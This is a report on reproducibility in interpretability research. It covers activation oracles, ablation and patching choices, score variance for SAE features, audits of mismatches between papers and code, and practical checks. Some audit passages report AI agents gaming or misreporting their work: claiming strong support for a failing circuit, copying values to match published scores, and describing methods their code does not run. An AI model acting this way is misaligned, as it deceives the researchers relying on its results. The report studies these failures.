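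The oracle's score also depends on how many activations it receives. Asked why a model was about to change its line of reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with only the last token's activation and 2.10 with the last 50. Qwen3-8B, given only the text, scored about the same as the oracle with 20 activations, so the oracle looks worse or better than the text-only baseline depending on the number of activations used.

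### An oracle made from steering vectors

Karvonen and colleagues train an oracle by adding LoRA adapters with about 175 million parameters to the model. Another researcher tried to do the same for Qwen3-8B with only steering vectors. Each of the 36 layers received one trained vector after its attention block and one after its MLP. Each vector has 4,096 entries, so the total is about 295,000 parameters, roughly a six-hundredth of the number in the LoRA adapters.

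The researcher kept the injection formula, the question-mark placeholders and nearly the same mix of a million training examples, but dropped about 5,000 examples with long inputs or answers because they used too much memory. The small oracle came close to the original on the secret-word test, but did much worse on PersonaQA. In this test, a model first learns facts about 100 invented people, such as their favourite food. The model then reads only a person's name, and the oracle has to find the facts in the model's activations.

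The small oracle correctly answered 6.8% of PersonaQA's open questions. The same oracle reached 11.5% when the researcher put a priming prompt before the name and then collected the activations. If the test asked about all six attributes of the 100 people, these scores correspond to about 41 and 69 correct answers, a difference that is probably too large to be chance. Karvonen and colleagues report about 14% for their open-model oracles without such a prompt. Priming would close about two thirds of the gap, but a fair comparison would prime their oracles too.

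PersonaQA also has a version with yes/no questions, on which the original paper reports 69%. The researcher warns against comparing this figure with the new results because of a suspected bug in the original evaluation code. The questions whose correct answer is "no" seem to vary from run to run, so two oracles might be tested on different questions.

In a control experiment, the original oracle still answered 60% of the yes/no questions correctly without any activations. If its 69% score with activations came from the same test, the activations added only 9 points, although that score is 19 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The oracle may have learned which answers are common, or the questions may contain clues to the answers. The small oracle fell to chance without activations or without its trained vectors, so its successes depend on both.

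Right answers could also come from the text. *Building Better Activation Oracles* mentions an early control in which a model received the preceding text instead of activations and did about as well as the oracle. The team doesn't consider that run reliable enough to be strong evidence.

### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Circuit researchers often ablate, or remove, a component such as an attention head to test whether the model depends on it. They do this by replacing the component's output. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the average output over many prompts, and resample ablation uses the output from a different prompt.

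Suppose a model scores "Paris" 3.5 points higher than "Rome". One head adds 3 to this gap on prompts about Paris and subtracts 1 on prompts about Rome, so its average contribution over an equal mix of the two is 1.

| What replaces the head's output | Contribution to the gap | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, the head is intact | 3 | 3.5 |
| Zeros | 0 | 0.5 |
| Its average | 1 | 1.5 |
| Its output on a Rome prompt | −1 | −0.5 |

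The model changes its answer only under resample ablation. All three results are correct, but the ablations measure different effects. Zero ablation removes everything the head writes, including what it adds on every prompt. Mean ablation keeps this constant part and removes what is specific to the prompt, while resampling also adds misleading information. Later layers may never have received an input like the one zero ablation produces during training, so they may fail for reasons unrelated to the head's function.

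The choice of ablation method also affects tests of whole circuits. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated. Suppose the full model scores 4 on a measure of that behaviour, with the circuit contributing 3 and the other components contributing 1 on every input. Zero ablation removes the constant contribution of 1, so the circuit reproduces 75% of the score, while mean ablation preserves it, so the circuit reproduces 100%.

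*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices in testing a circuit by ablation: the value that replaces the original activation, the size of the components, whether to ablate components or the connections between them, the token positions, whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. The options it lists give 384 combinations, though not all of them would be sensible. No two of the earlier studies it compares made all the same choices. One used specific tokens to find its circuit but all tokens to evaluate it.

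### Noise and replacement in activation patching

Unlike ablation, activation patching restores single activations after corrupting the prompt. Meng and colleagues used it to choose the layer for ROME, and their results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers. The pattern held under other noise settings, but these tests did not include ways of corrupting the prompt other than noise.

In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) compared adding noise to the subject with replacing it with a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time at the subject's last token. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16. With replacement, the peak hardly stood out, and it was two to five times lower across different numbers of restored layers.

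Zhang and Nanda also tried to recover a known circuit in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found groups of heads involved in this task, including name movers, which copy the right name, and negative name movers, which make it less likely. The table shows how many heads Zhang and Nanda found with each type of corruption when they measured the probability of the right name.

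| Group of heads | In the published circuit | Found with replacement | Found with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate token heads | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Negative name movers | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Induction heads | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 6 | 6 |

Each method found a different set of six of the 13 heads, so comparing only the totals would hide the disagreement. Neither method found most of the name movers. The measure also affected the results with replacement, where using the difference between the scores of the two names instead of the probability revealed the second negative name mover.

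Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise gives the model inputs unlike those it normally processes. One head in the first layer usually detects that "John" has already appeared. Noise largely prevented this, and patching then suggested that the head harms the model, whereas earlier work had found that it helps. Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative and don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise. They recommend using replacement and the difference in scores.

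Replacement is also limited because it removes only the information that differs between the two subjects. The Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are both European landmarks, so restoring an activation that encodes "European landmark" has no effect. Noise can also destroy the information the two subjects share.

Replacement also requires prompts with the same number of tokens, which still restricts current work. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) studies how models recover from corrupted text, but uses patching only for replaced words and misspellings. Deleted words and added distractions change the token count, so the positions no longer line up. The paper also excludes misspelled examples whose token count changes. Since a misspelling often splits a word into more tokens, the remaining examples may not be typical.

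### Variance in automated interpretability scores

To find out what an SAE feature represents, researchers often have a language model explain it from texts that activate it. A second model then tests the explanation, usually by using it to predict where the feature is active. Researchers use the resulting scores to compare types of SAE.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much these scores depend on the procedure. They varied the text collection (four options), the random draw of example texts (five), the model that writes the explanation (two) and the wording of the explanation (the original and three paraphrases). Separately, they compared three types of SAE. Gemini Flash did all the scoring. They used four scores:

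- Simulation is the correlation between the feature's activations and those predicted from the explanation.
- Detection tests whether the scoring model can pick out texts that activate the feature.
- Fuzzing tests whether it can judge if the right tokens are marked.
- Purity tests whether the texts that activate the feature most strongly contain the explained concept.

The table gives each source's share of the variance in percent.

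| Model and score | Text collection | Draw | Explaining model | Wording | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia-160M, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
| Pythia-160M, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Pythia-160M, purity | 24 | 63 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus-8B, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
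| Apertus-8B, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |
| Apertus-8B, purity | 23 | 62 | 9 | 5 | 1 |

The type of SAE, which researchers want to compare, never accounts for more than 15%. The exact figures are uncertain, because the paper's running text attributes 59% rather than 50% to the draw for simulation on Pythia, and 11% rather than 15% to the type of SAE for detection on Apertus. The shares also add up to about 100% without any share for differences between features, which the paper's formula includes, so they can't be shares of all the variance in the scores.

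The comparison probably also favours the authors' conclusion. They could compare the same feature across different texts and wordings. Different SAEs have different features, so between SAEs they could compare only the overall distributions, where differences between individual features cancel out. Still, the differences in distribution were small and inconsistent. The largest, between two SAE types on simulation for Pythia, was 0.44 standard deviations, and the same pair differed by only 0.01 on fuzzing.

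An average isn't enough because a feature's score can vary widely between draws. For one feature, all five draws led to nearly identical explanations, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with those in another about as much as two random lists of ten would, which is 0.4 features on average when there are around 240 to choose from. Choosing the "most interpretable" features from a single draw is therefore almost the same as choosing at random.

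Some of this instability may come from a problem in the experiment. The average simulation score for Pythia was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If the researchers drew examples independently for each of 239 features, chance should move the average by only about 0.02. Something probably affected all the features in a draw at once, perhaps the texts used for scoring. Detection scores on the same draws averaged between 0.61 and 0.63, so the cause doesn't seem to affect every type of score.

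Dependence on the text collection is easier to defend, because a feature for legal language can score well on contracts and badly on computer code. But the top features also didn't match between the Pile and C4, which are both largely general web text. The study covers one layer in each model and at most 267 features per condition, and van der Ben and colleagues don't claim that the shares apply elsewhere.

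### Ordinary tuning or a finding that belongs to the setup

When a result depends on injection strength, ablation method or scoring, the method may simply need tuning, as most machine learning does. In that case, a paper should report the chosen settings and how the researchers found them. The finding may instead reflect the setup more than the model, and then it will disappear when someone makes another reasonable choice.

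A method that fails at one injection strength may still be sound, because that strength may be too low or too high. But if the list of best features changes with every random draw, tuning cannot fix it, because no draw is more correct than another. The researcher then has to average over many draws or stop ranking individual features.

A result is more convincing if it holds across a wide range of values for a tunable setting. For example, a steering effect that appears at every strength from 5 to 20 is more convincing than one that appears only at 12. A result is also more convincing if the researcher chose the value on separate data. If ten settings all have a true accuracy of 50% and a researcher tests each on 100 questions, the best will score about 58% on average by chance. Karvonen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a validation set to choose between two oracle prompts.

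Controls should be varied in the same ways as the method. If a random vector of the same norm makes a model refuse as often as the steering vector does, the refusals come from the disturbance rather than the steering vector's direction. Oracles should also be tested without activations on each version of the test, since a score of 69% is only nine points above a baseline of 60%.

The size of an effect can also vary while the conclusion stays the same. In Pinto's analysis, changing the curve mostly preserved the direction of the shift but not its size. In a 2026 study of steering vectors, different versions of the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well. Rebuilding the vectors with other prompts would therefore still support the claim that they change behaviour, but not the claim that one of them is the model's direction for that behaviour.

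A similar experiment could test the peak in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL by replacing the Eiffel Tower with the Colosseum, then with a river, a politician and a chemical element, so that each subject shares less with the original. If the peak grows steadily towards the one found with noise, the two methods probably measure the same process and differ in how much information they remove. If it stays low even for the chemical element, the high peak is more likely a product of the noise.

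## How often code fails to support the paper, and which checks catch it

People found the cases so far one at a time, usually after getting a strange number and looking for the reason, so these cases can't show how common such problems are. Several groups have compared many papers with their code, and their counts range from one discrepancy per 45 repositories to more than six per paper. Much of that range comes from how thoroughly each group checked.

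### Thirty interpretability projects

Only one of these audits focuses on interpretability. Bai and colleagues applied their automated evaluator, MechEvalAgent, to 30 research outputs. In ten of them, an AI agent tested a known finding, such as the circuit that picks the right name in a sentence about John and Mary. In another ten, an agent explored an open question, such as how a model represents sarcasm. The last ten were repositories that people published with their papers, including the one for ROME.

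The evaluator answers a checklist of yes/no questions. Some are about the code, such as whether each block runs and computes what the text describes. For others, a fresh session repeats the experiment from the plan and the code without seeing the report, so it can't copy the reported figures. A repeated result counts as a match if it is within 5% of the original.

More than 90% of the outputs failed at least one reproducibility check, and 80% failed at least one coherence check, which includes whether the conclusions follow from the results. In one project, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2% of the baseline. A human-written repository about removing concepts from models lacked the code for two of the paper's evaluations.

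Three of the authors also went through the checklist by hand, one person per output, and took 2.2 hours on average. They found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others, and its verdicts agreed with theirs on more than 80% of items. Agreement fell to about 45% on average when the evaluator had only the report, or had the code but couldn't run it. These restricted versions mostly erred by marking too many items as failures.

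The evaluator also found a problem by running the code for the circuit whose correlation rose from 0.66 to 0.72 on a rerun. The agent's program had used only the first 20 examples (`examples[:20]`). The person who checked the same project noticed nothing wrong.

The 90% figure is weak evidence of how often published research fails silently. Agents produced two thirds of the outputs, although the human repositories did only slightly better, passing 78.9% of items against about 75% for the agents. Many failures were crashes from missing packages or mismatched array shapes, which are not silent, and agents had often fixed them in the next block of code. The reproducibility items also include redundant code, on which the evaluator and the human checkers agreed only 30–40% of the time.

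The scoring rule raises the figure further, because an item counted as failed if it failed in any of three runs. If the evaluator wrongly fails a sound item in 2% of runs, independently each time, a flawless project with ten reproducibility items would have a 45% chance of at least one failure.

The count of 51 extra issues is uncertain too. The appendix gives an average of 4.57 issues per project that only the evaluator found, which would make about 137 in total, and Bai and colleagues don't explain the difference. The evaluator's own developers judged whether its findings were correct.

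They report no finding about the mismatch between ROME's code and its equation, although one checklist item covers that kind of error. Rerunning the code alone wouldn't reveal the mismatch, because the faulty code reproduces the published averages.

### Other audits and their rates

*ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) listed 1,463 scores from the main tables of 36 papers at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Five people, working separately and with coding agents, reran the papers' code to try to reproduce each score. They reproduced 70.3% of the scores and got different values for 12.5%. Missing files or faulty code blocked another 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access.

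Of the scores that people could compute, 15% did not match the paper. The rate across the field is probably higher. Only 241 of 742 prominent papers had both code and experiments, and the team dropped six of the 50 it sampled from these because code or other files were unavailable.

The test for agreement was also lenient, accepting any score within about three standard deviations of the mean of the five runs. If the runs average 80 with a standard deviation of 1, any score from 77 to 83 counts as a match, so a wrong convention that lowers the score by two points would pass.

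In one repository, the code that loads TinyImageNet, a collection of small pictures, silently gave all 10,000 validation images the same label. An agent that used this code got a loss of 8.898, while the paper reports 2.303. A model that gave all 200 classes equal probability would have a loss of 5.3, and a loss worse than guessing suggests wrong labels rather than a weak model. Another paper didn't specify how to combine four distances, and the code for that table was missing. An agent summed them and got 60, while the average was 15. The choice between a sum and a mean caused similar confusion in the NLA and SAE losses.

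In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected conflicts between what a paper describes and what its code does. They found 42 conflicts by searching user complaints about 1,890 GitHub repositories, and 50 more in 171 reports of attempts to reproduce papers. About a quarter of the conflicts concern the loss function. In one conflict about the model, the paper describes multiplying a layer's output by one learned number and adding another, but the code first maps both numbers into the range from 0 to 1, so the added number can never be negative.

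The best two language models tested on finding these conflicts, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 Mini, found 46.7% of them, though newer models may do better. The models had most trouble with steps that are in the code but missing from the paper, which include hidden conventions. A model can check the code for each step the paper describes, but to find an omission it has to judge which details in the code matter, and the code contains many that no paper needs to mention.

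Baumgärtner and Gurevych manually checked the other conflicts the models had flagged in 20 papers and ended up with 129 confirmed conflicts, about 6.5 per paper. The papers came from their collection, so each already had at least one conflict.

An older audit with a small sample had similar results. Thomson, Reiter and Belz (*Common Flaws in Running Human Evaluation Experiments in NLP*, 2024) prepared to repeat six studies in which people rate computer-written text, and found flaws in all six. Only 13% of the researchers they contacted were willing and able to supply what a repeat would need, so these six were probably among the better-documented studies.

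| Audit | How people searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | User complaints | 42 conflicts in 1,890 repositories |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Reports of reproductions | 50 conflicts in 171 reports |
| Baumgärtner and Gurevych | Language models, then a check by hand | 129 conflicts in 20 papers |
| Wang and colleagues | Five reruns of each score | 183 of 1,212 computed scores differ |
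| Thomson and colleagues | Preparation for a full repeat | Flaws in 6 of 6 experiments |
| Bai and colleagues | Checklist and rerun | Over 90% of 30 outputs fail an item |

The rows count different things, so an average across them would not be meaningful. But the first three use nearly the same definition of a conflict, and among these, deliberate search finds about 300 times as many conflicts per paper as complaints do. A repository with no reported problems may therefore simply not have been read carefully. Thomson and colleagues cite a similar pattern in medicine, where a reviewer found flaws in 44% of submitted trials that came with data on individual patients and in 2% of those without.

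None of these rates applies directly to the conventions in interpretability. Baumgärtner and Gurevych exclude ordinary bugs and any wrong default that users can correct in a configuration file, so they wouldn't count a wrong injection scale in such a file.

Research by AI agents may need separate figures. *ScientistOne* (2026) reports 95 mismatches between method and code in 25 papers by automated research systems. In 37 of these mismatches, the code used a different class of algorithm from the one in the text. For example, some papers described a search guided by a language model, while the code followed a fixed rule and never called a model. Papers by people also contradict their code, in addition to leaving things out. In 55% of the real conflicts that Baumgärtner and Gurevych collected, the code does something different from what the text describes.

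### Whether released code is a sufficient specification

Researchers disagree about whether to follow the text or the code when they conflict. *PARNESS* (2026), which describes a system for automated research, calls the repository the "contract" between author and reader. The best argument for this view is that the numbers came from running code, so every choice that affected them should be in it, including those the authors never noticed making and so couldn't describe in the text. *Position* (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026) recounts that Edward Raff tried to rebuild 255 papers without looking at their code and succeeded with 63.5%. When the original authors helped, the rate rose to 85%, so much of the missing information existed but wasn't in the papers.

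In the NLA release, the prompt for Claude's summaries in the code differs from the one in the paper's appendix. The released models' output fits the version in the code.

Hicsonmez and colleagues take the opposite view, arguing that the paper conveys the ideas and gives readers grounds for judging them, and that the code should faithfully support the paper. If the code were the specification, it could never be wrong. ROME's mixed keys would be part of the method, and the collapses after single edits would be one of its properties. Other researchers could call the mixed keys an error only because the paper had an equation to compare with the code.

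Released code isn't always the code that produced the results. Thomson and colleagues found a script that would have shown raters one system's texts twice and another's not at all. Its authors said they introduced the mistake when they documented their code after the original experiment. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared bioinformatics papers with their software. Inconsistencies most often came from details that the developers considered inessential, and in some projects they had left the corresponding code out of the release.

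When a paper and its code conflict, Wang and colleagues follow the paper and record the discrepancy. In one case, the paper gives a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and the code has 10⁻³. Their rule makes the choice predictable, but it can't establish which value the authors used. Rerunning the experiment with each value might establish this, if only one of them gives the published score.

In interpretability, whether to follow the code or the paper when they disagree depends on whether the method comes with trained weights. A verbalizer needs the injection scale it was trained with, even if the paper gives a different one, so the training code has to take priority. ROME has no trained weights of its own, so users can correct the formula and get the method justified in the paper. Code alone can be enough to reproduce a number, but finding a mistake also requires a separate description of what the code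 should do.

### Seven checks and what each one misses

Tests that take a few lines of code would have caught most of the errors described in this report. The table lists seven such tests, starting with the one that takes the least effort.

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ship all constants in a metadata file and load them from it | Settings that differ from those in training | Mistakes in the file, and constants the program doesn't read from it |
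| Stop the program unless the injection token has the expected neighbours | A misplaced placeholder or one that the tokenizer has split | The wrong vector, or the wrong norm, in the right place |
| Print norms before and after each step | Missing, repeated or misplaced scaling | A vector of the right length from the wrong layer, or with the wrong sign |
| Put the true activation back and expect the normal loss | Errors in the code that changes the model or computes the loss | A wrong layer, if the program reads and writes at the same wrong point |
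| Match one published number with the published weights | Differences from the authors' setup that affect the score | Errors that the authors made too |
| Supply shuffled activations, or none | Scores that don't depend on the activation | A wrong layer or scale that still lets some information through |
| Test beyond the training context length | Failure on longer texts | Failure on other kinds of text |

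Marks proposed the fourth check when he and Bloom disagreed about the GPT-2 SAEs. Both would probably have passed it with a loss of about 3.3, because the true activations are fine at any position. Passing would still have helped by ruling out the code that puts vectors into the model, leaving the SAEs and the text as possible causes of the disagreement.

A program that never changes the model also passes this check. The researcher should therefore repeat the check with a vector of zeros, which ought to make the loss worse. Each of the other checks needs a similar test with a deliberate mistake. For example, if someone multiplies the injection scale by ten and no printed norm changes, the program is printing the norm of the wrong vector.

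Matching a published number is weaker evidence than it seems. In the *ReproBridge* experiments, Gemini 3.8 Flash obtained 869 matching scores from the original code, but an automated auditor rejected 173 of them, and a second auditor rejected 119. The reasons included copying a value and computing a different quantity. An honest human team is less likely to do this, but it can still get the right number through two errors that cancel.

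Hicsonmez and colleagues propose a less demanding version for peer review, in which authors submit their model's outputs and the scoring code. Reviewers in their small test needed about five minutes to check a short script and up to an hour for a long one. For an NLA, the outputs would be the original and reconstructed vectors, and anyone could compute the FVE with either baseline. This would settle disputes about scoring, but it can't show whether the activations came from the right layer.

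Testing without activations matters most for methods that answer in words, such as the oracle that got 60% of yes/no questions right with nothing injected. Shuffling activations is often the better control because the model still receives a normal activation, but from the wrong text. An empty input may disrupt the model's answers simply because it wasn't trained on any.

### The checks on a small NLA

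AlexWortega's rebuild for Qwen3-1.7B is a good example because its constants are public, and the expected values below follow from them. AlexWortega doesn't report running the whole sequence.

AlexWortega's sample program loads the prompts and tokens from the metadata file but hard-codes the layer index and the injection scale of 45.25. This works for these weights, but if a user switched to a verbalizer trained at norm 150, the program would load the right tokens and still inject at 45.25. Reading the scale from the file too would fix this.

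The program stops if the placeholder has the wrong neighbours. Adding a space before the placeholder tests this, because it should change the left neighbour and stop the program. Replacing a word at the start of the prompt would not stop it, although AlexWortega says the prompts must match exactly.

The user prints the norm of the raw activation, the norm after scaling, and the norm of the vector in the finished input sequence. The last two should both be 45.25. If the raw norm is 100 and the program multiplies by the scale instead of setting the norm, both will be 4,525.

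A norm of 0 would point to a different problem, numerical overflow. The model runs in half precision, a number format that can't represent values above 65,504. If a program squares and sums an activation's entries in this format, the sum becomes infinite when the norm is 256 or more, and dividing by the computed norm turns the vector into zeros. AlexWortega's program avoids this by converting the activation to a more precise format first.

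The user writes the true activation back to the output of block 18 at the last token and compares the model's next-token probabilities with those of a normal run. They should be the same apart from rounding. If the program writes the vector to the input of block 18, the block processes its own output and the probabilities change. Writing zeros should also change them.

The user can then insert the reconstruction in the same place, after the program scales it to the norm of the original activation. This scaling is necessary because the training loss ignores the norm, so the reconstructor's output can have any norm. Without it, a large change in the probabilities could come from the wrong norm rather than a poor explanation.

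The published FVE to reproduce is 0.353 on 200 held-out texts. The page also gives an FVE of 0.464 for the reconstructor when it reads the teacher's summaries. If a user gets 0.464 but not 0.353, the reconstructor and the scoring probably work, and the fault is in the verbalizer's prompt, injection or weights. If both figures are too low, the extraction, the reconstructor and the scoring are the first places to look.

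Using the same test texts is important. AlexWortega's page lists cosines for five sample phrases, which average 0.67. With the page's baseline of 0.78, that gives an FVE of 0.16, so a user who tried just these phrases might think a working program was broken. If the cosines vary as much across the 200 test texts as across these five phrases, a fresh sample of 200 should usually give an FVE within roughly 0.03 of the published one.

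Shuffling or removing the activations tests whether the score depends on them. If the user pairs each explanation with the activation from a different text, the FVE should fall well below 0. If the user leaves the placeholder's own embedding in the prompt instead of replacing it with an activation, the verbalizer will write the same explanation every time, because the sample program always picks the most likely next token. This makes the reconstruction constant, so it can't score above 0 on the texts that define the baseline. A score that stays near 0.353 would mean information is reaching the reconstructor by another route, for instance because the program passes it the original text instead of the explanation.

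AlexWortega's page doesn't give the length of the training texts, but the user can test for a length limit by computing the FVE separately for activations from around token 50, token 500 and token 5,000. A sudden drop would suggest a limit like the one in Bloom's SAEs, and the metadata file should then record it. The average over all positions could hide such a drop if most of the test texts are short.

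A rebuild can pass all seven checks and still produce false explanations. In one of AlexWortega's published examples, from a later version of the verbalizer, the text ends with "the Chinese government". The explanation describes "government" as the object of the preposition "by", a word that doesn't occur in the text, yet the reconstruction has a cosine of 0.78. Somebody has to read a few dozen explanations next to their source texts to find such errors.
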